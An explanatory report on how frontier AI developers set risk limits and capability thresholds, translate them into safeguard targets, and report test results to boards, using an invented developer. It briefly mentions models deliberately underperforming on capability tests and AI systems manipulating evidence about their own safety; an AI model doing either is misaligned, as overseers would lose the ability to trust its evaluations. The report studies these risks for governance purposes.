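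### The Berkeley recommendations

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the level at which severe risks would become intolerable. Raman and her co-authors at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote recommendations for companies and governments that have to choose those levels. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds soon, because reliable risk estimates may take a long time. They include large-scale discrimination and economic disruption among intolerable risks, as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

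A model crosses their threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is substantially more useful than existing sources, such as scientific papers and technical manuals. They require more than a detectable improvement, partly because treating every detectable improvement as intolerable would discourage companies from building sensitive tests.

They would leave a safety margin by setting the threshold well before the model becomes severely dangerous. For a model whose weights anyone can download, they suggest a threshold as low as halfway to human expert ability. They argue that some thresholds should apply regardless of safeguards, since users can often get around them or remove them by retraining the model. They would set a lower threshold for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, because society can usually patch software faster than it can build physical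 defences.

These principles are sensible, but they don't give a board a numerical limit on risk. The thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks describe abilities, not probabilities of harm, and a sample threshold for misinformation leaves the percentages as x and y. Raman and colleagues also call intolerable risks absolute, meaning that no benefit could justify them, but that can't mean that any chance of a catastrophe is intolerable. In the example, a mass-casualty attack already had a yearly chance of 1 in 50,000 without the model, and the board still has to decide how much its model may add to that.

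### Limits on marginal risk

A company can instead limit marginal risk, the increase over a chosen baseline. With its previous model as the baseline, small increases compound. Suppose the example developer allows each release to pose up to 25% more risk than the last, and five successive releases each add 20%. After the fifth, the risk is

1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.5

times its original level. The expected toll of C has risen from 10 deaths a year to about 25, although every release passed. After ten releases, it would be about 62.

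Raman and colleagues describe this way of managing risk as a "slippery slope". They are particularly concerned about models with downloadable weights, which the developer can't withdraw if the risk turns out to be too high. The simplest remedy is a fixed baseline, such as a world without any of the developer's models. This baseline gets harder to estimate over time, since nobody can observe what attackers would have done without AI. A rough estimate against it is still more useful to the board than a precise one against a baseline that moves with every release.

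### Comparing with competitors

Some companies also consider what their competitors have released. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies that let each company judge its safeguards partly by what other developers do. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if a competitor had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because its model would add little risk. Meta's policy considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

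A reasonable argument for this is that a decision should depend on what it would change. Suppose a competitor already sells a model that would help attackers just as much as the example developer's. If attackers would use that one instead, keeping the developer's model off the market would prevent hardly any deaths and would deprive the developer's customers of a useful product. It might also increase risk if those customers switched to a company with weaker safeguards.

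But two companies can use this argument to excuse each other. If their models are equally dangerous and attackers need only one, each company can truthfully report that withdrawing its own model would make no difference, even though withdrawing both would prevent all 10 expected deaths a year. With more companies, each has even less reason to act first, and the least careful company ends up setting the standard for the rest.

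The comparison also assumes that the competitor's model will remain available. Raman and colleagues point out that a company can quickly withdraw a model it runs on its own servers. A developer may also be unable to test how dangerous a competitor's model is, and has a commercial reason to assume the worst.

A board should therefore know how much difference its own release would make, but it shouldn't raise its limit because a competitor has exceeded it. If it decides to release anyway, it should record the decision as a breach of the limit and give its reasons. Raising the limit instead would hide from later boards that the company had once considered this much risk unacceptable.

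### What companies have said they will accept

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes safety frameworks as a way to develop AI while keeping risks "within tolerable levels". Few frameworks specify those levels. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

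The companies did especially badly at stating a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. No company stated what probability it would accept for a given severity of harm, and none documented how it had chosen its tolerance. Almost none had sought outside guidance or public input.

| Company | What it stated in 2025 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
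| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams | An acceptable probability |
| OpenAI | Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | An acceptable probability |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks | An acceptable probability, and any tolerance for loss of control |
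| Google DeepMind | Ability levels that bring a "heightened risk of severe harm" | A definition of severe harm |

C meets OpenAI's definition, but an OpenAI director couldn't tell from it whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an attack was acceptable.

xAI did publish some numerical limits. According to a comparison of company policies by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, the company aimed to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also aimed for a model that was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These are limits on test scores, not on harm. If users sent 10,000 restricted questions, a model just below the first limit could answer almost 500 of them, and the limit provides no way to work out how many people that might kill.

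The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues based their criteria on practices in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using a framework whose lead author also co-wrote the study. They scored only published policies, so a company might have a limit it hasn't published. The study also predates the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026. Still, a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall wasn't due to unsolved technical problems. Companies can choose an acceptable probability without a scientific breakthrough, though they may need one to check whether a model meets it.

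In a policy quoted by the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic acknowledged that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons risks. The institute found no safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

### Who should set the limit

Companies know their models best and can change a limit quickly, but they also profit from setting it too high. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in late 2024 and found general agreement that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Participants wanted several groups to take part, and limits that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. Many expected companies to underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. They agreed much less on whether to justify a particular limit by costs and benefits, expert opinion, other industries' limits or the public's preferences.

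The survey is better evidence about how to set thresholds than about whether to have them. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask participants directly whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and they acknowledge that the survey may have implied that they were. Some participants still doubted that thresholds were suitable, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. Only about 127 people answered the questions about who should set the limits.

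Regulators have a stronger claim to make the final decision, and Koessler and colleagues call them the most legitimate group to make it. They can also limit the industry's total risk, which no company can do alone. If ten developers each had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of causing a separate catastrophe, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1 in 100,000. A regulator could set an acceptable total and divide it among companies, much as aviation regulators divided their total among types of failure.

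But a national regulator can't represent everyone a model might harm. Raman and colleagues note that damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poorer one. They conclude that companies shouldn't set the limits alone, and cite a survey by Uuk and colleagues in which 51–78% of experts wanted third parties to set them.

A regulator could reasonably leave the probability estimates to specialists and consult the public on the slope of the curve. The public is poorly placed to judge whether C's chance is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. But the slope depends on how much worse it is for a million people to die together than separately, which isn't a technical question, and weapons experts have no special authority to answer it.

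For now, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies choose the number. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign must set clear and measurable thresholds for each systemic risk, justify them and include safety margins. The example developer could therefore choose one in a million as its limit for C, but it would have to explain why it hadn't chosen one in a billion.

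## Turning a risk limit into working thresholds

The example developer's board has limited the yearly chance of an event that kills more than 1,000 people to 1 in a million. The staff who train and test models can't use that number directly. They need to know which test scores should worry them, and how good the safeguards must be once a model reaches those scores.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses a risk model to translate a risk limit into thresholds for two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator (KRI) is usually a benchmark score. A key control indicator (KCI) measures how well a safeguard works, for example by the share of attacks it stops. The developer sets the thresholds in pairs. If a model reaches a KRI threshold, its safeguards must reach the matching KCI threshold, and if they can't, development stops until they can.

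In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on the Cybench hacking exercises needs level 3 protection on a published security scale. This requirement is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. But the scale covers protection against theft of the model, which wouldn't stop a paying customer from misusing it. Campos and colleagues therefore want KCIs for deployment as well as for containment. A deployment KCI might be the number of conversations each month in which users get around the safeguards.

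They add another type for models that are clearly capable of serious harm, where the developer needs positive evidence that the model won't cause it. They note that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a process that could provide strong evidence of this kind for large language models.

### Thresholds for the example developer

Campos and colleagues compare the limit to a budget that the developer can divide among risks. Suppose the example developer runs two models, and either could cause an event this large in four ways: an attack like C, a cyberattack on vital services, manipulation that leads to mass violence, or loss of control over the model. An equal split gives eight shares of

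0.000001 / 8 = 0.000000125

or 1.25 in 10 million a year. Since the shares add up to the limit, the chance of at least one such event stays within it however the risks are linked.

C's inherent risk is 1 in 100,000, which is 80 times its share. Safeguards must therefore remove 79/80 of it, or 98.75%. In general,

portion to remove = 1 − (share of the limit / inherent risk)

The weapons team can now write its pairs of thresholds. In this table, the KRI is the score on an invented biology test, and the current model scores 60%.

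| Test score (KRI) | Yearly chance of C before safeguards | Portion that safeguards must remove (KCI) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 10 million | None |
| 40% | 1 in 1 million | 87.5% |
| 60% | 1 in 100,000 | 98.75% |
| 80% | 1 in 10,000 | 99.875% |

The step from 98.75% to 99.875% looks small, but the safeguards can let through only a tenth as much.

Any two of the limit, the capability threshold and the safeguard threshold determine the third. Suppose the best available safeguards remove 95% of the risk. To stay within its share, a model's inherent risk could be at most 1 in 400,000, a quarter of the current model's. The developer would have to make the model less capable of helping with an attack, or not release it. Campos and colleagues think developers will often be in this position, because few safeguards exist for the most serious risks.

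Showing that the safeguards meet the KCI takes hundreds of test attacks. If 2 of 200 attacks succeed, the observed success rate is 1%, below the permitted 1.25%, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3%. To bring that bound down to 1.25%, the safeguard team would need to run about 240 attacks with no successes, or just over 500 with two.

The team must also apply the 98.75% to whole campaigns rather than individual requests. If each request has an independent 1.25% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 50 requests has a 47% chance of at least one success. Even if only 1.25% of campaigns succeed, the attackers behind them may be the most skilled, and could account for much more than 1.25% of the risk.

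### Equal shares, unequal shares and a reserve

An equal split is easy to explain, but it assumes that every risk is equally hard to reduce. Suppose the board instead keeps 2 in 10 million in reserve, allots 4 in 10 million to C in the current model, and divides the remaining 4 among the other seven risks. C then has to fall only 25-fold, so safeguards that remove 96% of that risk are enough. Each of the other risks has to stay below about 1 in 17.5 million, less than half its equal share.

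This makes sense if the other risks are cheap to reduce, but every event above 1,000 deaths counts the same toward the limit, so moving shares can raise the expected toll without breaching the limit. C's share allows 0.125 expected deaths a year under the equal split and 0.4 under the unequal split. Reducing the probability of cyberattacks that each kill 2,000 people by the same amount that C's rises would save almost no lives in comparison. The board should check the expected toll before it moves shares between risks.

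Campos and colleagues suggest that experts guide the split based on each capability's benefits and the company's priorities. For example, a company that wants to improve its model's coding might give cyber misuse a larger share. This is reasonable as long as the total stays fixed, though a product team can usually argue for the benefits more easily than outsiders can argue against the risk.

The reserve covers risks and models that nobody planned for. Without one, a third model would cut every equal share to 1 in 12 million. C in the first model would then have to fall 120-fold instead of 80-fold, even though that model had not changed. The board should hold the reserve, because a team that controls its own reserve will probably come to treat it as part of its allowance. An executive could ask for some of it, and the board would record how much it released and why.

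### Giving each component a budget

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide the budget by the parts of an AI system instead of by type of harm. They write the total risk as

R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

and give each part its own maximum. Suppose each part has a budget of 4 and the actual risks are 1, 1 and 6. The total of 8 is well within 12, but the model has exceeded its budget, so the operator has to act.

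CENTRY is a monitoring system that repeats this check while the AI system runs. It has access only to the AI system's inputs and outputs. It predicts the next interaction, measures how far the real one differs, and infers which component is most likely responsible. It can then restrict the data, computing power or models that the AI system uses. The aim is to keep all three risks within budget over a set future period, with at least a chosen probability.

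Banerjee and Raju support the design with mathematical guarantees and an illustrative example. The guarantees depend on stated assumptions, including that CENTRY's estimates of the chance of a breach are well calibrated and that an intervention that can fix the problem is available. For C, calibration is the main difficulty because there is no record of attacks to check the estimates against.

The split is also somewhat arbitrary, and Banerjee and Raju don't claim that the three parts cause risk independently. If an attack needed both dangerous training data and a capable model, removing either would prevent it, so there would be no correct way to divide the risk between them. Budgets for separate kinds of event avoid this problem. CENTRY's better idea is probably continuous monitoring, because a new dataset or tool can make last month's estimate wrong.

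### What triggers the companies' thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two types of threshold in companies' policies. An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the company released the model without further safeguards. A deployment threshold determines whether a model with that ability is safe enough to release with those safeguards in place. A similar threshold can apply to further training. These thresholds serve much the same purpose as KRI and KCI thresholds, but the companies don't derive them from a stated risk limit.

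The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets out what Anthropic plans to do at each capability threshold and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks specific categories of dangerous capability and has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 uses "Critical Capability Levels".

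| Policy | Trigger | What follows | Stated probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Filters, access controls and security at least as strong as Anthropic already uses | None |
| Anthropic, automated research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or AI progress doubles in speed | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment tests and an externally reviewed report | None |
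| OpenAI | High or Critical capability in a tracked category | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | None |
| Google DeepMind | A Critical Capability Level, with earlier tests meant to give warning | A company body must find the safety case adequate before general release | None |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

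Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusually precise. The cost of replacing its researchers with AI must be within five times what it pays them. The threshold defines doubled progress as two years of normal progress in one year, and automation must plausibly be a substantial cause. These figures measure what AI can do but don't show how many people it might hurt.

The weapons threshold relies on the word "significantly". The example model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.10% to 0.15%. One assessor might call that significant because the chance has grown by half, while another might dismiss it because the chance is still tiny. Under the board's limit, an equal share allows a rise of only 0.000625 percentage points, so both assessors would agree that the model's rise of 0.05 points is too large.

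Anthropic's plans are also weaker than its recommendations in places. For novel weapons, it plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, but it recommends that the industry have security that could resist even well-resourced attackers. That would probably mean level 4 on the scale in the Cybench example.

The companies also respond differently when a model reaches a threshold. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Meta can stop the release, while OpenAI and Anthropic apply particular safeguards.

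OpenAI applied its highest threshold, Critical, in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. This was cautious, because OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra had crossed the threshold. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. But the Critical threshold doesn't specify how much risk may remain once those safeguards are in place.

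### The EU code's rules for accepting risk

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to decide in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks the code prioritises, they define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, and can also use its tendencies or estimates of harm. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For other risks, companies can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. They must judge each risk and the overall risk.

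If a risk isn't acceptable, the company can add safeguards and reassess the model, hold it back, or withdraw a model it has already released. If the company releases the model, it has to explain why in a report on the model.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code lets companies express their estimates as a risk score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another suitable format, using words or numbers. A company could therefore comply by rating a risk as "moderate". This lets companies assess risks they can't yet quantify, but two companies could give the same rating to very different risks.

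OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the code's structure. It has a section on accepting risk, and it sets tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices fit the code and California law, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

The code also requires a safety margin, a gap between the estimate and the limit to allow for error and change. Ziosi and colleagues list what the margin should cover:

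- changes in the source of the risk, such as a model becoming more capable after its assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that fail to bring out what the model can do
- failures of safeguards, for example because attackers get around them or somebody turns them off

They find that companies often leave such margins out when they apply capability thresholds.

The size of the margin can matter more than how the board splits the limit. If the board wanted C to stay within its equal share even at the upper end of the weapons team's 90% range (1 in 3,900), safeguards would have to cut the risk about 2,000-fold, removing 99.95% of it instead of 98.75%. Testing that would take about 6,000 attack campaigns with no successes. With word ratings, the developer would have no comparable way to decide how large a gap to leave between "moderate" and "high".

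A developer can also build the margin into the capability threshold. If the safeguards needed at a score of 60% take six months to build, the weapons team could start building them when a model reaches 45%. Campos and colleagues go further and recommend setting the thresholds before the final training run. The developer would forecast which thresholds the model will cross using scaling laws, which predict how capability grows with computing power. It could then build the safeguards before a release deadline gives it a reason to accept weaker ones.

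Margins can also be too large. If the team that estimates attempts, the team that estimates uplift and the safeguard team each add a hidden tenfold margin, the result will be 1,000 times more cautious than their best guesses imply. It is better for each team to report its best guess and range, and for the board to apply one margin that everyone can see.

### When capability is a poor guide to risk

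A capability score measures the model, but risk also depends on the people who use it. If ten times as many people attempted attacks, C would rise to 1 in 10,000 without any change in the model's test score. Campos and colleagues therefore also recommend external KRIs, such as how much criminals use AI. The weapons team could recalculate its table whenever those indicators changed.

Ziosi and colleagues consider capability criteria poorly suited to risks that a model's performance doesn't reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. B is similar, because a model that is capable of handling crisis conversations can still handle some of them badly. B's KRI should therefore be the rate of dangerous replies.

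Even for attacks, it may be hard to identify the right capability to test. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, criticise Google DeepMind's plan to look for the minimum set of abilities a model needs to cause severe harm. They argue that practical knowledge of biology, the ability to learn new skills, and good long-term planning could each be enough to help someone develop an engineered pathogen. A company that tested only the first would miss the other two.

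The Frontier Model Forum defends capability thresholds by arguing that AI developers don't have the decades of failure data that nuclear engineers use, so their risk estimates are mostly qualitative. A capability threshold lets a company prepare for a harm that has never happened, without building expensive safeguards years too early. The Forum also says that companies consider safeguards and society's resilience later, when they decide whether to deploy a model. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it recommends that companies across the industry make a strong argument that the model is safe.

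That is a good defence of using capability as an alarm, because an alarm needs only a rough connection to the danger if it goes off early enough. It is a much weaker defence of treating a low score as proof of safety, because a decision to release without safeguards depends on that connection holding in every important case.

### Thresholds that move

A threshold constrains a company only if the company keeps to it when doing so is inconvenient. Suppose the example developer's safeguards remove 95% of C. The remaining risk is 5 in 10 million, four times C's equal share. The developer could improve the safeguards, or the board could raise the limit to 4 in a million, which would let the same model pass with no reduction in risk.

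Companies have revised their policies several times, sometimes in ways that made them less demanding.

| Company | Earlier policy | Later policy | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Don't train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep risk acceptable (2025) | Separate its own plans from industry recommendations that it won't promise to follow alone (2026) | If it paused alone, less careful developers could set the pace |
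| OpenAI | Track persuasion as a catastrophic risk (2023) | Stop tracking it (2025) | Persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm |
| OpenAI | Release a model only if its risk after safeguards is medium or lower (2023) | Release a High-capability model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk (2025) | Clearer guidance and stronger requirements |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described its commitment as covering the company's own models. Anthropic (2026) introduced the new approach in February, saying that it kept what had worked and made the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. By July, Anthropic had published four further versions. Its argument against pausing alone has some force, since a pause by one company might do little to reduce total risk. But Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears hasn't yet arisen, so it gave up a firm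 commitment in advance. It has kept some commitments that apply if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. Collman and colleagues had already noted that an earlier revision dropped Anthropic's promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

OpenAI's removal of persuasion as a risk category is harder to judge. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argues that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from dealing with it. The original Critical level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief, and such a model could plausibly contribute to severe harm. Harmful manipulation has since reappeared among the risk tiers in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which suggests that outside rules can lead a company to restore a category it has dropped.

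OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the update strengthens its safeguard rules. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, agrees that the new version is more sensibly structured and clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework isn't much of a commitment. Both can be right, because a company can require more kinds of evidence without saying how strong the evidence must be.

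These revisions don't prove that companies move a threshold whenever a model reaches it. OpenAI, for example, announced that Astra might have reached Critical. Companies also need to correct thresholds that turn out to be badly designed. The example developer could make its corrections more credible by applying the old and new thresholds to the same model and publishing both results. If the model fails the old threshold and passes the new one, outsiders will at least know that the change affected the decision.

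### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman and colleagues reviewed five companies' frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept or set out a process for estimating probabilities. They wrote their critique for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The series presents its contributors' views, not MIRI's.

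They especially criticize how the frameworks treat false negatives, where a test fails to detect a dangerous ability. A company might promise safeguards for any model that reaches a threshold, when its policy covers only models that it believes have reached it. A dangerous model could score below the threshold because of poor elicitation or because it deliberately underperforms.

The example developer's figures show how much this matters. Suppose its safeguards are perfect but it switches them on only when a test detects the dangerous ability, and the test misses that ability 10% of the time. Averaged over those misses, the yearly chance of C is

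0.10 × 0.00001 = 0.000001

This uses up the board's entire limit and is eight times C's equal share. To stay within that share, the test could miss the ability at most 1.25% of the time, even with perfect safeguards. A developer that reports how well its safeguards work but not how often its tests miss the ability has therefore left out a figure needed to calculate the risk.

Collman and colleagues also want companies to estimate risks they haven't identified. They point out that Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't understand the ability well enough, while also promising to make a compelling case that it had overlooked no substantial risk. They would prefer a rough estimate to none, and say that organizations in mature industries, including NASA, often publish estimates of catastrophic failure.

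The lack of failure data that the Frontier Model Forum pointed out is a problem here too. Anthropic's 2026 policy has since partly addressed the criticism by requiring reports that assess the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The policy also warns that capable AI systems might manipulate the evidence about their own safety. Campos and colleagues, who want developers to state a numerical risk limit, concede that current methods can't rigorously show that a given KCI keeps risk below that limit.

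The charge is strongest where companies could measure the error but don't publish it. For example, the positive controls that Kaur recommends would show how often a developer's tests miss a dangerous ability. A figure for risks that nobody has thought of is much closer to a guess, and a company could easily choose one small enough to fit the budget. The board could instead keep part of its reserve for those risks, rather than allocating all of it to risks it already knows about.

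## Reporting risk from teams to the board and regulators

The example developer's safeguards must stop 98.75% of attacks to keep C, the mass-casualty attack, within its share of the board's limit. The safeguard team has the relevant test results. The directors meet a few times a year and read a summary, so they depend on what each writer between the team and the board decided to keep.

### One test result on its way to the board

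Suppose the safeguard team runs 200 attack campaigns and two succeed. That is a success rate of 1%, just inside the permitted 1.25%. The team's evaluation record contains the transcripts, the version of the model and four facts that nobody could guess from the headline figure:

- With only 200 campaigns, the true success rate could be as high as about 3%.
- One tester thinks a third campaign succeeded. The grader marked it as a failure because the model's answer left out a step.
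- All 200 campaigns were in English.
- Last quarter's test was different. It had 150 campaigns in English, of which one succeeded, and 50 in other languages, of which three succeeded.

The result then passes through four more documents.

| Document | What it contains | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk register | Safeguards stop 99% of attacks, so C's yearly chance falls to 1 in 10 million | An owner, a deadline and a link to a harm | The transcripts and the tester's objection |
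| Team indicators | 99% stopped, against a threshold of 98.75% | A comparison with last quarter's 98% | The number of campaigns and their languages |
| Executive summary | Weapons safeguards are above target and improving | A judgement about what the figures mean | The figures |
| Board paper | A green light | A place beside the company's other risks | The reason for the colour |

A risk register lists the risks an organisation has identified. Each entry typically describes the risk, estimates it, lists the safeguards and names the person responsible. This should be an individual, because if an entry is assigned to "the safety team", everyone on the team can assume that someone else is dealing with it.

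Each of these documents is useful, because directors can't read 200 transcripts and a success rate means little to them until somebody connects it to a harm. But "improving" is wrong, because successes among campaigns in English went from 1 in 150 to 2 in 200. The overall rate fell because the team stopped testing the languages in which the safeguards had done worst.

The tester's objection matters even more, because a third success would raise the rate to 1.5% and put C over its share of the limit. If the true rate were 3%, C would be at 2.4 times its share. The board should receive any fact that could change its decision, and all four of these could. The register should have a field for each of them (uncertainty, dissent, untested areas and changes of method), and anyone who drops one from a later document should have to record why.

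### Three lines and an internal auditor

The people who write these summaries often want the model released, so a company also needs people who can challenge them. Companies in many industries organise this with the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could apply it.

The first line is the managers who build the product. They are responsible for its risks and report on them to the board, typically with risk registers and heat maps. The second line, which includes the risk and legal teams, helps those managers and challenges their work. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the first two lines are doing their jobs. It is independent of management and reports directly to the board.

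In the example, the head of safeguards would be responsible for the result. The risk team should ask why the tests in other languages disappeared. An internal auditor could trace the green light in the board paper back to the transcripts and find the objection that somebody had dropped.

Without internal audit, part-time directors rely on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes how the board would benefit from two separate reports, one from the chief risk officer estimating the risk and one from the head of internal audit on how far to trust that estimate. Internal audit could also give whistleblowers someone to approach outside their own chain of command.

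The three lines of defence model has well-known weaknesses. Managers may have more to gain from profit than from caution. The risk team may lack the expertise to challenge engineers, and may not realise that it sees only what the engineers choose to show. When several groups share responsibility for a risk, each may rely on the others to manage it. Internal auditors can also come to side with management.

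There is little evidence that the model works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. One survey of 37 audit heads at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units. But the study was small and measured only perceptions, and a bank's experience may not carry over to an AI laboratory. The case for internal audit at AI companies therefore rests mostly on the argument that somebody independent should check the figures. That argument seems strong enough to justify trying internal audit.

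*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between model-level, system-level and governance-level audits. In the example, a model-level audit would check whether the disputed campaign succeeded, a system-level audit would check whether the filter is on for every customer, and a governance-level audit would check whether the tester's objection reached the board. Model-level audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. The paper puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a company that audited its models once a year would release about three major models between audits.

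A company can hire its own auditors, outsource the work or combine the two. Outsiders are more independent, but giving them access to source code and unreleased models creates a security risk. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists and controls how much each of them sees. That seems practical, provided the board appoints the head of audit and the chief executive can't unilaterally dismiss them.

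### What banks found when they tried to add up their risks

Even honest reports fail if the company can't assemble the data. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* in 2013. The document, which bankers usually call BCBS 239, explains that many banks couldn't add up their exposures quickly or accurately when the financial crisis began in 2007. Eleven of its principles apply to banks' own systems and reports, and the online Open Risk Manual gives their wording in its entry *BCBS 239*. Four of those eleven translate easily to an AI developer.

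| Principle | What a bank should be able to do | Equivalent for the example developer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Produce reliable figures, mostly by automated means | The board's figure for C matches the evaluation record, and nobody retyped it |
| Completeness | Capture every material risk across the group and break it down by business line, region and so on | C's estimate covers every product and language, as well as staff's own use of the model |
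| Timeliness | Produce up-to-date figures at a pace that suits the risk | The estimate for a new model arrives before its release |
| Adaptability | Answer unexpected questions, including in a crisis | Staff can quickly list every customer who uses the model without its filter |

Speed and accuracy can conflict. A figure that the developer needs within an hour of an attack will be less accurate than one that takes a month, so the developer should decide in advance how much accuracy it will give up for speed.

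Banks have found the principles very hard to meet. Compliance was due in 2016, but an earlier edition of the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* found that no bank had fully complied by the end of 2018. The 2023 edition, which uses data from June 2022, found that 2 of 31 large banks complied with every principle, and that no principle had full compliance from all 31. Average ratings for timeliness and for the accuracy of reports had fallen since 2019, while those for completeness and adaptability had hardly changed.

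Most ratings were "largely compliant" or better, so this record is less bad than it sounds. Some of the decline may have come from stricter inspections and weaknesses that the pandemic exposed. Still, these are rich companies, and their supervisors had pressed them for years to fix a known problem.

The causes were fairly mundane. Banks had old computer systems that didn't work together, and staff moved data between them by hand. Several had no shared definitions. Some boards paid little attention to data, so projects to improve it were often underfunded. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) reports that banks still struggle to trace figures to their source, and that some struggle to produce unplanned reports during a crisis.

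An AI developer has some advantages over a bank because it is younger, has fewer old systems and may have only a few models to track. But banks measure most of their risks in money, whereas the example developer's three risks involve dollars, common deaths and a very rare catastrophe. The developer's tests also change with almost every model. Agreeing on definitions and giving every test result a permanent reference number would probably take much less work now than after ten more releases.

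The developer could also run fire drills, as some banks do. On an ordinary day, a director could ask which customers have the filter switched off and time how long staff take to find out. If it takes two weeks, the company would probably be too slow to respond well to an attack.

### A one-page board paper

The example developer's board paper could put each risk on its own line. In this example, only C has safeguards so far, so the figures for A (fraud) and B (deaths after crisis conversations) are the same before and after safeguards. The whole example is invented, including the ranges, trends and limits for A and B.

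| Risk, after safeguards | Best estimate for a year | 90% range | Limit | Trend | Decision requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fraud | $200 million | $120–320 million | $150 million | Up from $170 million last year | Spend $20 million on checks that should prevent $60 million of fraud |
| B: deaths after crisis conversations | 20 deaths | 12–34 deaths | 20 deaths | Up from 16, in line with use of the model | Spend $30 million on a safeguard that should prevent 2 deaths |
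| C: attack that kills on a mass scale | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 300 million to 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 8 million | Unclear, because the tests changed | Keep biology features restricted until 500 more test campaigns are complete |

C's range combines the weapons team's uncertainty about attackers with the safeguard team's uncertainty about its test. It assumes, perhaps optimistically, that stopping 99% of test campaigns removes 99% of the risk.

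Below the table, the paper needs a short note on each risk. The note for C might read:

> Two of 200 test campaigns got past the safeguards. One tester counts a third campaign as a success, which would put C over its limit. Testers used only English this quarter, but three of last quarter's four successes were in other languages.

That takes only three sentences, so lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving it out.

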